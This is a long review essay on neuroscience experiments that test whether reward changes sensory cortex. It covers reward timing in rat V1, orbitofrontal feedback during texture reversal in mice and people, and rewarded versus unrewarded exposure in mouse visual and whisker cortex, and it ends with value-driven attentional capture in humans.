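The primary visual cortex, or V1, is the first area of cortex to receive signals from the eyes, and researchers long thought it was purely sensory. In 2006 Marshall Shuler and Mark Bear fitted rats with goggles that flashed a light, and gave them a drop of water some time after the flash. At first, MIT News reported, neurons in V1 responded only to the light. With experience, many stayed active after the light went out, until the water was due. Others stopped firing during the interval, or fired most around the time the rat expected the water.

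Chubykin, Roach and colleagues (2013), in *A Cholinergic Mechanism for Reward Timing Within Primary Visual Cortex*, traced this learning to acetylcholine. They gave pieces of visual cortex electrical pulses and activated acetylcholine receptors at a fixed delay after each one. Over time, the burst of firing after each pulse lengthened until it lasted about as long as the delay. PsyPost reported that acetylcholine affected only networks that had recently been active, which is what an eligibility trace would produce. *Contributions of cortical feedback to sensory processing in primary visual cortex* reports that in living rats, acetylcholine from the basal forebrain matters for learning a new interval but not for expressing one already learned. Light that activates acetylcholine-releasing cells in the visual cortex can also replace the reward, although it probably excites some local inhibitory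 cells too.

So far, only models explain how a network could store a length of time. Gavornik, Hussain Shuler and colleagues simulated V1 neurons that excite one another through sideways connections (*Learning reward timing in cortex through reward dependent expression of synaptic plasticity*, 2009). The stronger these connections, the longer the neurons keep one another firing after a flash. Reward-dependent plasticity was enough to tune the connections to the right interval. The simulation shows that the mechanism would work, but not that rats use it.

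The delay between flash and water is a fact about the world, like the juice that follows a tone, so a neutral world model would include it too. Learning the delay therefore doesn't show that these neurons encode value. A better test is whether V1 learns the delay just as well when the second event does not matter to the animal. *Visual Cues Predictive of Behaviorally Neutral Outcomes* reports that V1 does not. When a flash predicted a neutral event, neurons stayed active after the flash but did not mark the interval, and when it predicted something unpleasant, this lingering activity was suppressed. A system that only learned to predict its input would be expected to time the second event equally well whether it was water, neutral or unpleasant.

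The result for unpleasant events is also hard to reconcile with the idea that acetylcholine only signals importance. The cells that release acetylcholine respond to punishment, so if importance were enough, V1 should have learned to time the unpleasant event as well. Either the cortex must receive another signal that indicates whether the outcome was good, or the animal's different behaviour while it waits must be changing V1's activity.

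### Feedback from the orbitofrontal cortex

Neuromodulators spread widely, but the orbitofrontal cortex can reach sensory areas through direct connections. In *Value-guided remapping of sensory cortex by lateral orbitofrontal cortex*, Banerjee, Parente and colleagues (2020) examined what these connections do when the rules of a task change. They trained mice to distinguish two grades of sandpaper with their whiskers. A mouse got sugar water if it licked a spout after touching the rewarded texture, and heard a burst of mild white noise if it licked after touching the other. Once a mouse could reliably tell the textures apart, they swapped the textures' roles. Performance fell to chance or below, but all 11 mice learned the new rule within four or five days.

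The experimenters tracked the same neurons throughout, using a fluorescent protein that glows when a cell is active. In the lateral (outer) part of the orbitofrontal cortex, neurons responded only modestly to rewards that a trained mouse expected. Just after the swap, they responded strongly to both unexpected rewards and licks that unexpectedly brought no reward. These responses weakened as the mice relearned the task. Rewards for a third texture, whose value had not changed, did not produce this increase.

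By contrast, the response of neurons in the primary somatosensory cortex (S1), which handles touch, to the rewarded texture grew during the original training and dropped after the swap. Because the swap separated texture from outcome, Banerjee and colleagues could test which one each neuron followed. At first, more S1 neurons kept preferring the previously rewarded texture than switched to the new one. By the time the mice had mastered the new rule, a substantial group had switched, and some previously silent or indifferent neurons had come to prefer the newly rewarded texture.

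Most of that analysis covers the two seconds in which mice licked and drank, so the responses it measured might reflect the taste of sugar or the movement of the tongue. But responses during the touch, before the reward came, also shifted towards the newly rewarded texture. The mice's overall whisker movements did not change after the swap.

To test whether the orbitofrontal cortex caused the change, the experimenters gave its neurons an artificial receptor that let an injected drug quieten them. Mice treated this way throughout training learned the original rule normally but had trouble with the reversal and kept licking for the old texture. They could still learn that an entirely new texture brought reward. Many of their S1 neurons kept their old preference, and the shift in responses to touch did not appear. In normal mice, some S1 neurons responded differently to a reward depending on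 whether the previous trial had ended in reward or punishment. This effect was also absent in the treated mice.

The orbitofrontal cortex is therefore necessary for the remapping, at least in this task, though how directly it acts is less clear. Banerjee and colleagues traced connections from the lateral orbitofrontal cortex to S1, but the drug silenced the cells themselves, which also project to other areas of cortex, the amygdala and the thalamus. The influence could have travelled by any of these routes. After the swap, the silenced mice also licked for the right texture less often and so collected fewer rewards for it. S1 might have failed to remap because the mice had not learned the rule, with or without a teaching signal from the frontal cortex. Silencing only the fibres that end in S1, in mice given the same number of rewards, would distinguish these explanations.

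The experiment also did not test whether the mice felt the newly rewarded sandpaper more accurately. The neurons may have become better at predicting sugar without becoming better at distinguishing rough from smooth.

### The same arrangement in people?

In *Orbitofrontal-sensory cortical interactions in learning and adaptive decision-making*, Rao, Six and colleagues (2025) describe a study from one of their own laboratories that found a counterpart in people. Thirty-two volunteers lay in a scanner while small pins pressed one of two patterns against the right index fingertip. They learned whether to respond to each pattern or hold back. The better choice led to a reward 70% of the time and the worse one 30%, and partway through each block the two patterns swapped roles.

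Activity in the lateral orbitofrontal cortex rose just after the exchange and fell as people adapted. It also became more closely linked with activity in S1 for a while. Activity patterns in S1 reflected outcomes only after people had relearned the task. This order would be expected if the orbitofrontal cortex was guiding the changes in S1, but the scans can only show that activity in the two regions was related. Rao and colleagues say that establishing the direction of influence would require methods such as brain stimulation.

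Touch on the right hand goes mainly to the left side of the brain. The left S1 continued to distinguish the two patterns of pins, while the right S1, which gets little direct input from that finger, came to reflect whether the person's choice had been rewarded. If that division is general, the human brain may keep its record of the touch intact and store the outcome elsewhere, instead of changing one set of neurons to carry both. In the mouse experiment, the two kinds of information were mixed within one area, and often within one neuron.

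Rao and colleagues combine these results by proposing that sensory areas send the orbitofrontal cortex a compressed summary of the situation, including the uncertainty about what is there. In their proposal, the orbitofrontal cortex uses this summary to infer which state of the task the animal is in, and its feedback then acts as a teaching signal that reshapes the sensory areas. As the animal becomes expert, sensory areas may take over some of the representation of value. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that parts of this are speculative. They also say that the mouse experiment silenced the projection from the orbitofrontal cortex to S1, but Banerjee and colleagues silenced the cells, which is weaker evidence than silencing the projection would be.

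Their review gives good reasons not to assume that the mouse results apply directly to people. Direct connections from the orbitofrontal cortex to primary visual and primary auditory cortex seem to exist only in rodents. In primates, the feedback for vision and hearing goes mostly to higher areas, which process objects and speech, for example, though for touch it also reaches the primary area. Researchers also disagree about which part of the human orbitofrontal cortex, if any, corresponds to the rodent one. In people and monkeys, damage to the region makes it harder to cope with reversals mainly when rewards are uncertain, and has little effect when the rule is strict, as it was for the mice. Still, the region clearly matters for updating values in primates. *Distinct roles of monkey OFC-subcortical pathways in adaptive behavior* reports that silencing it on both sides of the brain made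 two monkeys worse at adjusting when pictures changed in value.

### Inhibitory neurons as a gate

Much of the feedback from the frontal cortex may work through interneurons, cells that act on their neighbours, rather than by directly exciting the neurons it changes. One large group, the somatostatin interneurons, inhibits nearby excitatory neurons, often at the outer branches where feedback from other areas arrives. *Reward coding across mouse visual cortical areas* describes how activating orbitofrontal fibres in V1 recruits these cells and suppresses responses to what the mouse sees. Disrupting the same projection makes mice worse at learning what a visual cue predicts. This manipulation targeted the pathway itself, unlike Banerjee's silencing. Rao and colleagues think the pathway mainly quietens responses to unrewarded stimuli, so that the rewarded ones stand out.

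A change in these interneurons can also outlast the task. Mosso, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Long-lasting, subtype-specific regulation of somatostatin interneurons during sensory learning*, taught mice in their home cages that a puff of air on the whiskers meant water was coming. They then measured the interneurons' response to a puff in a different setting, where no water was available. After five days of training, the response had fallen by more than 40%, but it did not fall in mice that got as many puffs at times unrelated to the water. Only one subtype of the cells was responsible for the drop, and by the tenth day its response had fallen by more than half.

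If the outer branches of excitatory neurons receive less inhibition, active inputs should change the connections there more easily, so these cells could control how much an animal learns from a touch. However, the comparison does not isolate reward, because the puff predicted an event for the trained mice but nothing for the others. Surprise or predictability could explain the difference, and a third group for which the puff predicted something neutral would help to test this. The change was also temporary, since responses in three mice had returned to their original level after several weeks without training.

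### Attention marks the connections, reward licenses the change

Two monkey experiments that Kilgard's thesis describes as its inspiration suggest that the trace left by activity does not by itself determine which connections change. Gregg Recanzone and colleagues gave two groups of monkeys identical sounds and touches. One group had to respond to changes in the touch and ignore the sounds, and the other did the reverse. After weeks of training, the cortical maps had changed only for the sense each group attended to. Ehud Ahissar and colleagues used one auditory neuron's firing to trigger a sound that activated a second neuron, so that the two fired together. The link between them grew much stronger when the monkeys were using the sound in a task than when they were ignoring it.

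In both cases neurons on the two sides of many synapses must have been active together without much lasting effect. Pieter Roelfsema, a neuroscientist in Amsterdam, has developed a proposal with several colleagues that would explain this. When an animal chooses a response, the neurons that represent the choice send feedback to the sensory neurons that contributed to it. This feedback, which Roelfsema identifies with attention, marks the synapses that were responsible. A neuromodulator then announces to the whole network whether the outcome was better or worse than expected, and only the marked synapses change. In the notation of the earlier example, with *f* for the strength of feedback to a neuron,

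$$\Delta w = \eta\,(m + \delta f)\,e$$

Suppose two synapses each have a trace of 0.37 when an unexpected reward arrives. The connection whose neuron gets full feedback (*f* = 1) grows by 0.044, while the one whose neuron gets none grows by only 0.007, as it would have without the reward. The juice therefore no longer strengthens the connection carrying the fan's hum, provided that the hum played no part in the animal's choice. The baseline *m* is added here to match the earlier rule, as Roelfsema's models concentrate on the part that depends on reward.

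This would make learning far more efficient, because the brain would not need hundreds of repetitions to find out which active synapses were irrelevant. It also resembles backpropagation, the standard method for training artificial networks, which calculates a separate error for each unit by working backwards from the output. Gerstner and colleagues note that backpropagation requires finely tuned feedback, but that Roelfsema's kind of feedback can produce similar learning in a network that has one intermediate layer and selects a single response at a time.

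Experimenters have shown that adding dopamine or acetylcholine can change neurons' tuning, and that suppressing orbitofrontal neurons can prevent a change. They have not shown in these experiments that feedback marks individual synapses for a later reward signal to act on. The monkeys' maps fit that idea, but attention could also have changed them more simply, by making neurons fire more strongly or by releasing more acetylcholine. A strict version of the proposal also conflicts with the macaque experiments in which VTA stimulation improved perception of images the animals could not consciously see. Enough dopamine may make the feedback unnecessary, or the feedback may operate without awareness.

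*Hierarchy of prediction errors shapes context-dependent sensory representations* (2024) models the sandpaper task using similar ideas. A learner that has mastered a rule makes small, steady errors in predicting reward. When the rule changes, these errors suddenly become much more variable. In the model, this produces a second kind of error, which signals that the learner's whole account of the task may be wrong. The orbitofrontal cortex represents this second error in the model and uses somatostatin interneurons to turn attention away from the old texture. Recordings from mice doing the task are consistent with the model, but they don't establish that the orbitofrontal cortex computes the second error in this way.

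Dopamine may already be partly specific, although in all these schemes the reward signal is the same everywhere and something else makes it specific. In *Dopamine encodes deep network teaching signals for individual learning trajectories*, Liebana, Laffere and colleagues (2025) trained mice for weeks to turn a wheel according to whether a striped pattern appeared on the left or right. Some mice learned a response to the pattern on one side only and made the other response by default. In those mice, dopamine release in part of the striatum came to follow the pattern on the side they had learned. Manipulating the dopamine with light changed only some of the links between stimulus and choice, and its effects differed from those of a real reward.

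An artificial network reproduced these results only when it had several teaching signals, each of which adjusted some of the connections. The network also had to learn how to represent the patterns, not just their values. The light experiments are causal evidence that dopamine can act selectively in the striatum. They don't show whether it is as selective in sensory cortex, where dopamine fibres are sparser.

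## How much does reward add to what exposure alone would teach?

Dopamine can change a sensory map, but repeated exposure to a sight or sound may also change it without any reward, as the baseline term in the three-factor rule allows. To measure what reward adds, an experimenter needs three groups of animals: one that sees a pattern and gets a reward, one that sees it just as often and gets nothing, and one that never sees it. The difference between the unrewarded and unexposed animals is the effect of exposure, and the difference between the rewarded and unrewarded animals is what reward adds.

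The rewarded group and the exposure-only group should differ only in reward, which is hard to arrange. Mice work for water only when they are thirsty, and thirsty mice run more and are probably more alert than mice that can drink whenever they like.

### Stripes with and without water

Henschke, Dylda and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Association Enhances Stimulus-Specific Representations in Primary Visual Cortex*, came close to this design with seven groups of nine mice. They imaged neurons in V1 while each mouse stood or ran on a treadmill. On the first day they showed moving stripes at four orientations and noted which orientations each neuron preferred. Over the next five days, six of the groups saw stripes at a single orientation for 15 minutes a day, and the seventh saw none. Then all the mice repeated the first day's test.

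Three of the groups that saw the stripes got no reward. Two of these saw them on the walls of a virtual corridor, and their neurons' preferences did not change significantly. The third watched stripes drift across a single screen at a constant speed, and fewer neurons preferred the orientation of those stripes afterwards. The three rewarded groups drank water in the corridor. In all three, neurons that preferred the familiar stripes became more common relative to neurons that preferred stripes at right angles.

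In mice that learned to lick for water at a particular place, the average preference of the recorded neurons moved almost 14 degrees towards the familiar stripes. It moved less than half a degree both in mice that ran the same kind of corridor without water and in mice that never saw the stripes. In this comparison, reward accounted for the whole shift, and exposure alone had no measurable effect.

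One group of rewarded mice received water at random points along the corridor, so they did not have to learn anything to get it. Their V1 neurons changed about as much as those of the mice that had to lick in the right place. This is hard to reconcile with Hui and colleagues' conclusion that a sound has to gain control over a rat's behaviour before the cortical area representing that sound expands. At least for stripes in mouse V1, receiving water while the pattern is in view seems to be enough to produce the change.

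Unfortunately, only the rewarded mice were thirsty. They spent 80% of their time running, compared with 34% for the unrewarded mice, and running makes V1 neurons respond more strongly. Within each group, the mice that ran more did not show larger changes, which counts against running as the main cause. Henschke and colleagues acknowledge that running might still matter if it only needs to exceed some threshold. A group of thirsty mice that drank just as often, but never while the stripes were in view, would have helped rule this out.

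They also cite an earlier experiment in which mice ran while watching stripes for an hour a day, without reward. Those mice's neurons did shift towards the familiar orientation. Five 15-minute sessions may be too short for exposure alone to have an effect, in which case reward speeds up a change that exposure would eventually have produced.

Five of the mice that had learned the task were then given an additional corridor, which had stripes at a different orientation and also led to water. The share of neurons that responded to one corridor but not the other rose from 13% to 29%. The two patterns became easier to tell apart from the neurons' activity, whereas they should have become harder to tell apart if reward preserved only the distinctions that predict different outcomes. However, the corridors also differed in length, so telling them apart may have helped the mice know where to lick.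 No unrewarded mice saw both patterns, so exposure alone might have had the same effect.

### Two places in one animal's visual field

Thirst cannot explain a difference between two stimuli that the same thirsty animal sees in the same session. In *Conditioning sharpens the spatial representation of rewarded stimuli*, Goltstein, Meijer and Pennartz (2018) showed mice identical stripes in two neighbouring parts of the visual field. A moving arm brought vanilla dessert soon after stripes appeared in one place, but brought none after they appeared in the other. The mice had 10 to 17 daily sessions of 40 to 60 trials.

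The experimenters then measured responses in V1 under anaesthesia, when the mice could not be expecting a reward or preparing to lick. In nine mice, the response to stripes in the unrewarded place had fallen relative to the response to stripes of an orientation not used in training. The response in the rewarded place had not changed significantly. The response to the unrewarded place also overlapped less with the patch of cortex that responded to the rewarded place, although the overall map of the visual field stayed the same.

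In Goltstein's experiment, reward may have kept one response from declining as responses usually do with repetition. That would fit Henschke's results, where V1 in mice that watched stripes on a single screen also responded less selectively to an unrewarded pattern after five days. But Goltstein's mice could also learn that stripes in one place brought no reward, so their experience of those stripes was not neutral.

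### Twenty-two flicks of a whisker

An experiment on touch tracked this kind of difference as it developed. Thirty-five thirsty mice first spent about a week learning to lick a spout for water when they heard a brief tone. Then the experimenters also began to flick one of each mouse's whiskers. They randomly assigned 19 mice to receive water for licking after a flick and 16 to receive none. The tone continued to bring water for both groups, so all the mice had a reason to stay alert.

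The groups' behaviour diverged after 22 flicks, about 14 minutes into the first session. The rewarded mice licked increasingly often after a flick, and the unrewarded mice soon learned not to. Silencing the whisker area of the cortex prevented other mice from learning to lick for the water, but silencing the nearby forepaw area did not.

At the end of every session, once the mice had lost interest and stopped licking, the experimenters flicked the whisker another 50 times and imaged the same neurons in the whisker area each time. From the two days before whisker training began to the two days after its first session, the average response rose in the rewarded mice and fell in the unrewarded ones. Cells that send signals to a second touch area showed the same divergence, but those that send signals to the motor cortex showed no significant overall change.

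Among experiments with ordinary rewards, this is probably the best evidence against the separation hypothesis in early sensory cortex. The whisker flicks were the same, mice were randomly assigned to get the reward or not, and the measurement took place outside the task. But water, like juice, is itself sensory input, so a learner that only predicted its input might also respond more to the rewarded flicks. Adding a group whose flicks reliably predicted some neutral event would show whether prediction alone explains the effect.

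The experiment is less informative about what reward adds to exposure, because exposure was not neutral for the 16 unrewarded mice. They had recently learned that licking after a tone brings water, so many of them also tried licking after a flick. Each time no water came, the reward prediction error was probably negative, which could have weakened the connections that carry the flick. The experiment therefore compares mice that were pleasantly surprised with mice that were disappointed. If neutral flicks would have left the response unchanged, reward added only the rise, and disappointment caused the fall. If neutral flicks would have lowered the response, reward added more than the rise.

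### Water paired with images that people could not see

With human volunteers, attention is harder to rule out. In most studies of perceptual learning, people practise much the same task they are later tested on. The review *Dual mechanisms governing reward-driven perceptual learning* points out that this makes any effect of reward hard to separate from the effects of attention and deliberate decisions. It therefore recommends pairing a stimulus with a reward while people have no task to do.

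In 2009, Aaron Seitz, Dongho Kim and Takeo Watanabe paired visual patterns with drops of water as a reward. According to Medical Xpress (2009), their volunteers went without food and drink for five hours, then looked at a spot in the middle of a screen while occasional drops of water reached their mouths through a tube. Along with the water, the researchers showed one eye patterns at a particular orientation, which the volunteers could not see because other patterns flashing in front of the other eye suppressed them. Afterwards, the volunteers were better at discriminating the orientation that had come with the water. In *It was nice not seeing you*, a commentary in the same issue of the journal, Jessup and O'Doherty (2009) write that the result challenges the view that perceptual learning needs awareness and focused attention.

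People can hardly decide to study a pattern they don't know is there, so the reward must have worked in some other way. The macaque experiment with unseen faces and bodies also suggests this.

Pascucci, Mastropasqua and Turatto (2015), in *Monetary Reward Modulates Task-Irrelevant Perceptual Learning for Invisible Stimuli*, had people do a task in the middle of a screen for a high or low reward while invisible patterns appeared off to the side. They were paid only after the experiment. Their perception of the invisible patterns improved more when the reward was high. Exposure alone does not explain the difference, because the patterns appeared in both conditions, but the higher reward may also have made people more alert.

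Reward probably helps more with invisible patterns like these than with visible ones, since exposure to something so faint may teach very little by itself. These experiments show that reward can increase perceptual learning in people, but not that people need a reward to learn about things they can see clearly.

### What mice learned without any water

Zhong, Baptista and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised pretraining in biological neural networks*, recorded from much more of the visual cortex than the other experimenters did. They imaged about 20,000 to 90,000 neurons at once, in V1 and the surrounding higher visual areas, while mice ran through two virtual corridors. In a typical pair, one corridor's wall pattern came from a photograph of leaves and the other's from a photograph of circles. A sound played at a random point in each corridor. For the task mice, it meant that water was available,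 but only in the leaf corridor. A second group ran through the same corridors for similar periods and heard the same sounds, but never got water there. A third group, also without water, ran through corridors with plain stripes.

To measure how well a neuron distinguished the two corridors, the experimenters divided the difference between its average responses by the average of its standard deviations:

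$$d' = \frac{\mu_1 - \mu_2}{(\sigma_1 + \sigma_2)/2}$$

A neuron that averages 10 in the leaf corridor and 7 in the circle corridor, with a standard deviation of 6 in both, scores 3/6 = 0.5. A neuron counted as selective if it scored at least 0.3 in either direction.

After about two weeks, many more neurons were selective in the medial visual areas, which lie towards the midline of the brain. This happened in both the four task mice and the nine mice that never got water. It did not happen in the three mice that had seen only stripes, so the mice had to see the textures, not just run through virtual corridors. The increase included neurons that preferred the circles and others that preferred the leaves.

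The experimenters then added a corridor with a different part of the leaf photograph, which never led to water. The task mice licked there at first but stopped within about another week. By then their medial neurons distinguished the two leaf patterns much better than those of untrained mice did. The same was true of the unrewarded mice, for whom neither pattern had ever had consequences, so reward was not needed to learn this distinction.

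The groups differed clearly only in the anterior (front) visual areas. After training, some neurons there became active when a task mouse entered the leaf corridor and stopped firing when water arrived. Their activity began to rise several seconds before the first lick, so it did not simply reflect licking. In the new leaf corridor, these neurons were more active on runs when the mouse licked, and their activity faded once the mouse had learned that no water would come. Zhong and colleagues interpret this activity as a prediction of reward. They found no such neurons in the unrewarded mice.

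With only four task mice, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference between the groups in the medial areas. The main tests also compare each group with its own earlier state or with untrained mice, rather than comparing the task mice with the unrewarded ones, so they show that both groups changed but not that they changed equally. On the other hand, only the task mice were thirsty, which should have made the two groups less alike.

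### Does exposure make later learning faster?

If the changes without reward are useful, mice that already know the corridors should learn to find water in them sooner. Zhong and colleagues tested this with 23 other mice. Eleven ran through textured corridors for ten days without water, seven ran through striped ones, and five had neither experience. All 23 then trained for five days with water in one of two textured corridors.

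On the first day that the mice had to lick to get the water, those that had already seen the textures learned to tell the corridors apart, and the other two groups did not. By the fifth day all three groups were doing well. The advantage over the mice that had seen stripes was statistically significant only on that first day, and the experimenters did not correct for comparing the groups on several days. The evidence that earlier experience helped is therefore stronger than the evidence that the particular textures mattered.

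Schmid, Haziq and colleagues (2024), in *Passive exposure to task-relevant stimuli enhances categorization learning*, found a similar benefit in hearing. Their mice learned to go left when a sound rose in pitch and right when it fell. Some also heard such sounds about 3,600 times a day in their home cages, where the sounds had no consequences. These mice learned the task faster, whether the exposure came before training or on the same days. They were also better with intermediate sounds not used in training. After three more weeks of practice, the mice without exposure had caught up. The main comparison covers only the faster learners in each group, though the slower ones showed a similar trend.

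To explain the benefit, Schmid and colleagues trained artificial networks on a version of the task. A network with a single layer of connections did not benefit from exposure beforehand. The results from the mice fitted better with networks whose early layers learned the statistical structure of the sounds without feedback, while later layers used feedback to learn which response to make. If the brain works like the simplest such network, reward trains only the readout (the connections that turn a representation into a decision) and leaves the representation unchanged, so the separation hypothesis is correct. But faster learning after exposure doesn't establish the hypothesis, because exposure could help just as much in a brain where reward also alters the early layers.

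### A passing signal or a stored change?

Neurons in the visual cortex often change their firing around the time of a reward, which can look like learning even if the change doesn't last. *Reward coding across mouse visual cortical areas* indicates how common such activity is, based on 54,039 units, most of them presumably single neurons, in 54 mice that licked for water when a repeating image changed. Later in each session, the mice saw the same sequence of images with no task and no water.

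About a fifth of the units (11,032) passed a strict test for a reward signal. Their firing around a reward had to differ both from their firing at matching moments in the replay and from their firing after changes the mouse had missed. Two thirds of these units responded less with the reward than without it. This share fell from 86% in V1 to 51% in the anteromedial area, which is the highest area in the visual hierarchy.

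The analysis selected units whose responses changed when the task and the water were absent, so it found a signal that depends on the situation. This does not show that the neurons' tuning to the images changed. The signal may also partly reflect licking, because water usually arrived within about 10 milliseconds of a lick. At least three quarters of the units in nearly every area differed between rewarded licks and unrewarded bouts of licking, which partly separates reward from licking, but the mice also saw different things after the two kinds of lick. Some of the apparent suppression after a reward may be the end of a build-up before it.

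An experimenter who records only while an animal is working for water can therefore mistake a temporary signal for a new representation. This risk is smaller in three of the experiments, because the whisker experiment ended each day with unrewarded flicks, Goltstein's mice were under anaesthesia, and Henschke's mice were tested outside the rewarded corridor. The changes in those experiments lasted beyond the reward itself.

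Zhong's task mice, by contrast, were expecting water during the recordings. The activity in their anterior areas is a passing signal in this sense, since it rises with expectation and stops when the water comes. It appeared only after training, so training must have left some lasting change, but that change could be in the connections from another region without altering how anterior neurons respond to the textures. This concern applies less to the medial neurons, because mice that never expected water developed the same kind of selectivity.

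### Why the experiments seem to disagree

Henschke's results suggest that exposure does nothing without reward, and Zhong's suggest that it does nearly everything. The experiments differ in more than the presence of water:

| Experiment | What the unrewarded stimulus meant | Thirst matched? | Where and what they measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Henschke and colleagues | Nothing, as there was no water in the setting | No | V1, preference for one orientation |
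| Goltstein and colleagues | No dessert this time | Yes, same animals | V1, size and overlap of responses |
| Whisker flicks | Licking now brings nothing | Yes | Primary touch cortex, size of response |
| Zhong and colleagues | Nothing, as there was no water in the setting | No | V1 and higher areas, ability to distinguish two textures |

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in which brain areas the groups recorded. In Zhong's mice, the share of selective neurons in V1 hardly changed, whether or not the mice received water. Exposure had its main effect in the medial areas, where Henschke's group did not record. The two sets of results are therefore compatible, although we might have expected some increase in V1 in Zhong's task mice, since rewarded mice showed one in Henschke's experiment and in several others. Zhong and colleagues suggest that differences in tasks or measurements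 may explain why theirs did not.

The stimuli probably matter as well. An adult mouse's V1 already contains neurons that respond to stripes of every orientation, so there is little to learn from seeing more stripes. A photograph of leaves contains combinations of features that the mouse has never seen, and a system that learns by predicting its input can learn more from them.

The choice of measure can also change the result for a single neuron. Suppose reward doubled the averages and standard deviations of the neuron that averaged 10 for leaves and 7 for circles. It would then average 20 for leaves and 14 for circles, with a standard deviation of 12, so its *d′* would still be 6/12 = 0.5. An experimenter who measured the size of responses, as in the whisker experiment, would report a large effect of reward, while one who measured selectivity with *d′* would report none.

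Selectivity can also miss changes in how neurons work together. In *How reward and experience shape neural population dynamics in mouse visual cortex*, Madrid-Carvajal, Jeswanth and colleagues (2026) looked for such changes in Zhong's recordings, using three rewarded and three unrewarded mice. They broke the activity down into components, each a group of neurons whose activity follows the same time course within a run and varies together in strength from run to run. After learning, three components were enough to describe the rewarded mice's activity, while describing the unrewarded mice's activity took about four. The two groups of mice had not differed significantly before learning.

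The largest components of activity in the rewarded mice also distinguished leaves from circles. In the unrewarded mice, this information was mostly in smaller components. So both groups had learned the distinction, but it dominated activity only in the mice for which it predicted water. This would presumably make the distinction easier for other brain regions to use.

Three mice per group is very few, and the main comparison appears to count each mouse twice, once at the entrance to the corridor and once around the sound. Madrid-Carvajal and colleagues note that the rewarded mice may have been sniffing, whisking or preparing to lick, which nobody recorded. Activity related to those movements could produce part of the pattern. Testing the same mice outside the task, once they had stopped expecting water, would show whether the new arrangement was stored.

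### Which parts of sensory learning need reward?

Mice can learn to distinguish complex textures without being rewarded for it, and much of this learning seems to take place in the medial visual areas. Something close to the separation hypothesis may hold for this part of the world model. But the whisker experiment and Goltstein's comparison both show that how strongly the primary areas respond to a particular stimulus depends on whether it has led to a reward, even after the reward is gone. Henschke's results suggest the same about the number of V1 neurons that prefer a pattern, but the difference in thirst makes this less certain.

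In these mice, the strongest evidence for lasting effects of reward comes from primary visual and touch cortex, and the strongest evidence for learning without reward comes from higher visual areas. This is nearly the reverse of what Byrnes expected, which was that early sensory areas would learn from prediction alone and some higher areas would receive a reward signal. The anterior areas fit his expectation better, because a prediction of reward appeared there and not in the medial areas.

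These comparisons support gating more than the other three routes by which reward could enter a world model, since reward seems to strengthen or preserve the trace that a stimulus leaves. Selection has less support, because the unrewarded mice in Zhong's experiment learned to distinguish two leaf patterns that had no consequences. Reward may therefore affect how prominent a distinction is more than whether the brain makes it.

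Dopamine may still have contributed to learning in the unrewarded mice. The corridors were new to them, and unpredicted neutral cues released dopamine in Costa's rats. If novelty had the same effect in Zhong's mice, learning in the medial areas could have depended on a dopamine signal unrelated to value. Blocking dopamine receptors while mice explored the corridors without water would test this. If the medial neurons still became selective, their learning would require neither dopamine nor reward.

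## Does past reward change what people notice?

Reward seemed to make what Zhong's mice had learned more prominent, and something similar may happen in people. A colour that has earned someone money might stand out to them afterwards, even though they could always see it clearly.

Psychologists have long recognised two influences on attention. People look for what they want to find, such as a friend's green coat in a crowd, and they look at anything physically conspicuous, such as a flashing light, whether they want to or not. Value-driven attentional capture would be a third influence, in which people involuntarily attend to a feature because it once came with a reward. Researchers usually test for it by measuring how long people take to find one thing while a previously rewarded colour is also on the screen.

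### Colours that used to earn money

Anderson, Laurent and Yantis (2011), in *Value-driven attentional capture*, had 26 people search displays of coloured shapes for the one that was red or green and report whether the line inside it was vertical or horizontal. For half of them, a correct answer usually earned 5 cents and occasionally 1 cent when the target was red, and the reverse when it was green. Red targets therefore earned an average of 4.2 cents and green targets 1.8. The colours were swapped for the other half. Nobody told them that the colours differed in value, but they had 1,008 trials to learn this.

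Then the payments stopped and the task changed. People now looked for the one shape that differed from the other five, such as a diamond among circles. The target was never red or green, and the experimenters told people to ignore colour. On half of the 480 trials, one of the other shapes was red or green. Someone who ignored colour completely would have been just as fast on those trials as on the others.

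They were slightly slower, as were 24 other people who had a shorter training session with larger payments:

| Training | No trained colour | Low-value colour | High-value colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,008 trials | 665 ms | 673 ms | 681 ms |
| 240 trials | 667 ms | 675 ms | 682 ms |
| 240 trials, tested again 4 to 21 days later | 614 ms | 624 ms | 630 ms |

The high-value colour slowed people's responses by about 16 milliseconds, or just over 2%, a delay nobody would notice in daily life. Neither of the usual influences on attention easily explains this, because the colour was irrelevant to the task and no more conspicuous than the others. Eight people who took the test without any training were no slower when red or green appeared.

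Anderson and colleagues tested whether the delay arose because a once-valuable colour drew attention to its location or because it unsettled people in general. On the next trial, people took 66 milliseconds longer when the target appeared where a high-value colour had just been than when it appeared elsewhere. People are often slow to return attention to a place they have just withdrawn it from, so this suggests that their attention had gone to the coloured shape.

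### When looking costs money

These people had spent hundreds of trials deliberately looking for red and green. *When goals conflict with values* (Le Pelley, Pearson and colleagues, 2015) introduced the other standard experiment, in which the coloured shape is never the target. People look for a diamond among circles. Most of the shapes are grey, but one circle is usually coloured, and its colour indicates whether a correct answer will earn a large or small reward.

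*Attentional capture by Pavlovian reward-signalling distractors in visual search* (Watson, Pearson and colleagues, 2019) describes a version of the task in which a correct answer earns a tenth of a point for every millisecond under one second, and ten times as much if the distractor circle is in the high-reward colour. An answer that takes 600 milliseconds therefore earns 40 or 400 points, and each further 10 milliseconds of delay reduces the score by 1 or 10 points. People have the most to gain from ignoring the circle when it is in the high-reward colour. Yet Le Pelley and colleagues found that this colour drew attention and eye movements more than the low-reward colour did, so people lost some of the reward it signalled.

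Garre-Frutos, Vadillo and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *The role of selective attention in value-modulated attentional capture*. In an online version of the task with 153 people, responses took an average of 684 milliseconds when every shape was grey, 728 with a low-reward circle and 734 with a high-reward one. Most of the slowdown came from having a single coloured shape among grey ones, and the higher reward added only about 6 milliseconds.

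Reward also affects where people look when the shape that signals it does not stand out physically. *Don't let it distract you* describes an experiment by Failing and colleagues in which every shape was coloured and people lost the payment if they looked at the one that signalled reward. They knew this, but still looked at the high-reward colour more often than at the low-reward one. They did so mainly with their fastest eye movements, which leave little time for deciding where to look.

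People might still be glancing at the circle on purpose, as a poor strategy for finding out whether a bonus was available. To test this, Watson and colleagues gave 263 students 288 trials with points, then told them that no more points were available, so the colours were no longer useful. Over the remaining 48 trials, the high-reward colour continued to slow the students more than the low-reward colour did, and the difference did not shrink significantly. The points had earned them only virtual medals, so the effect does not require money.

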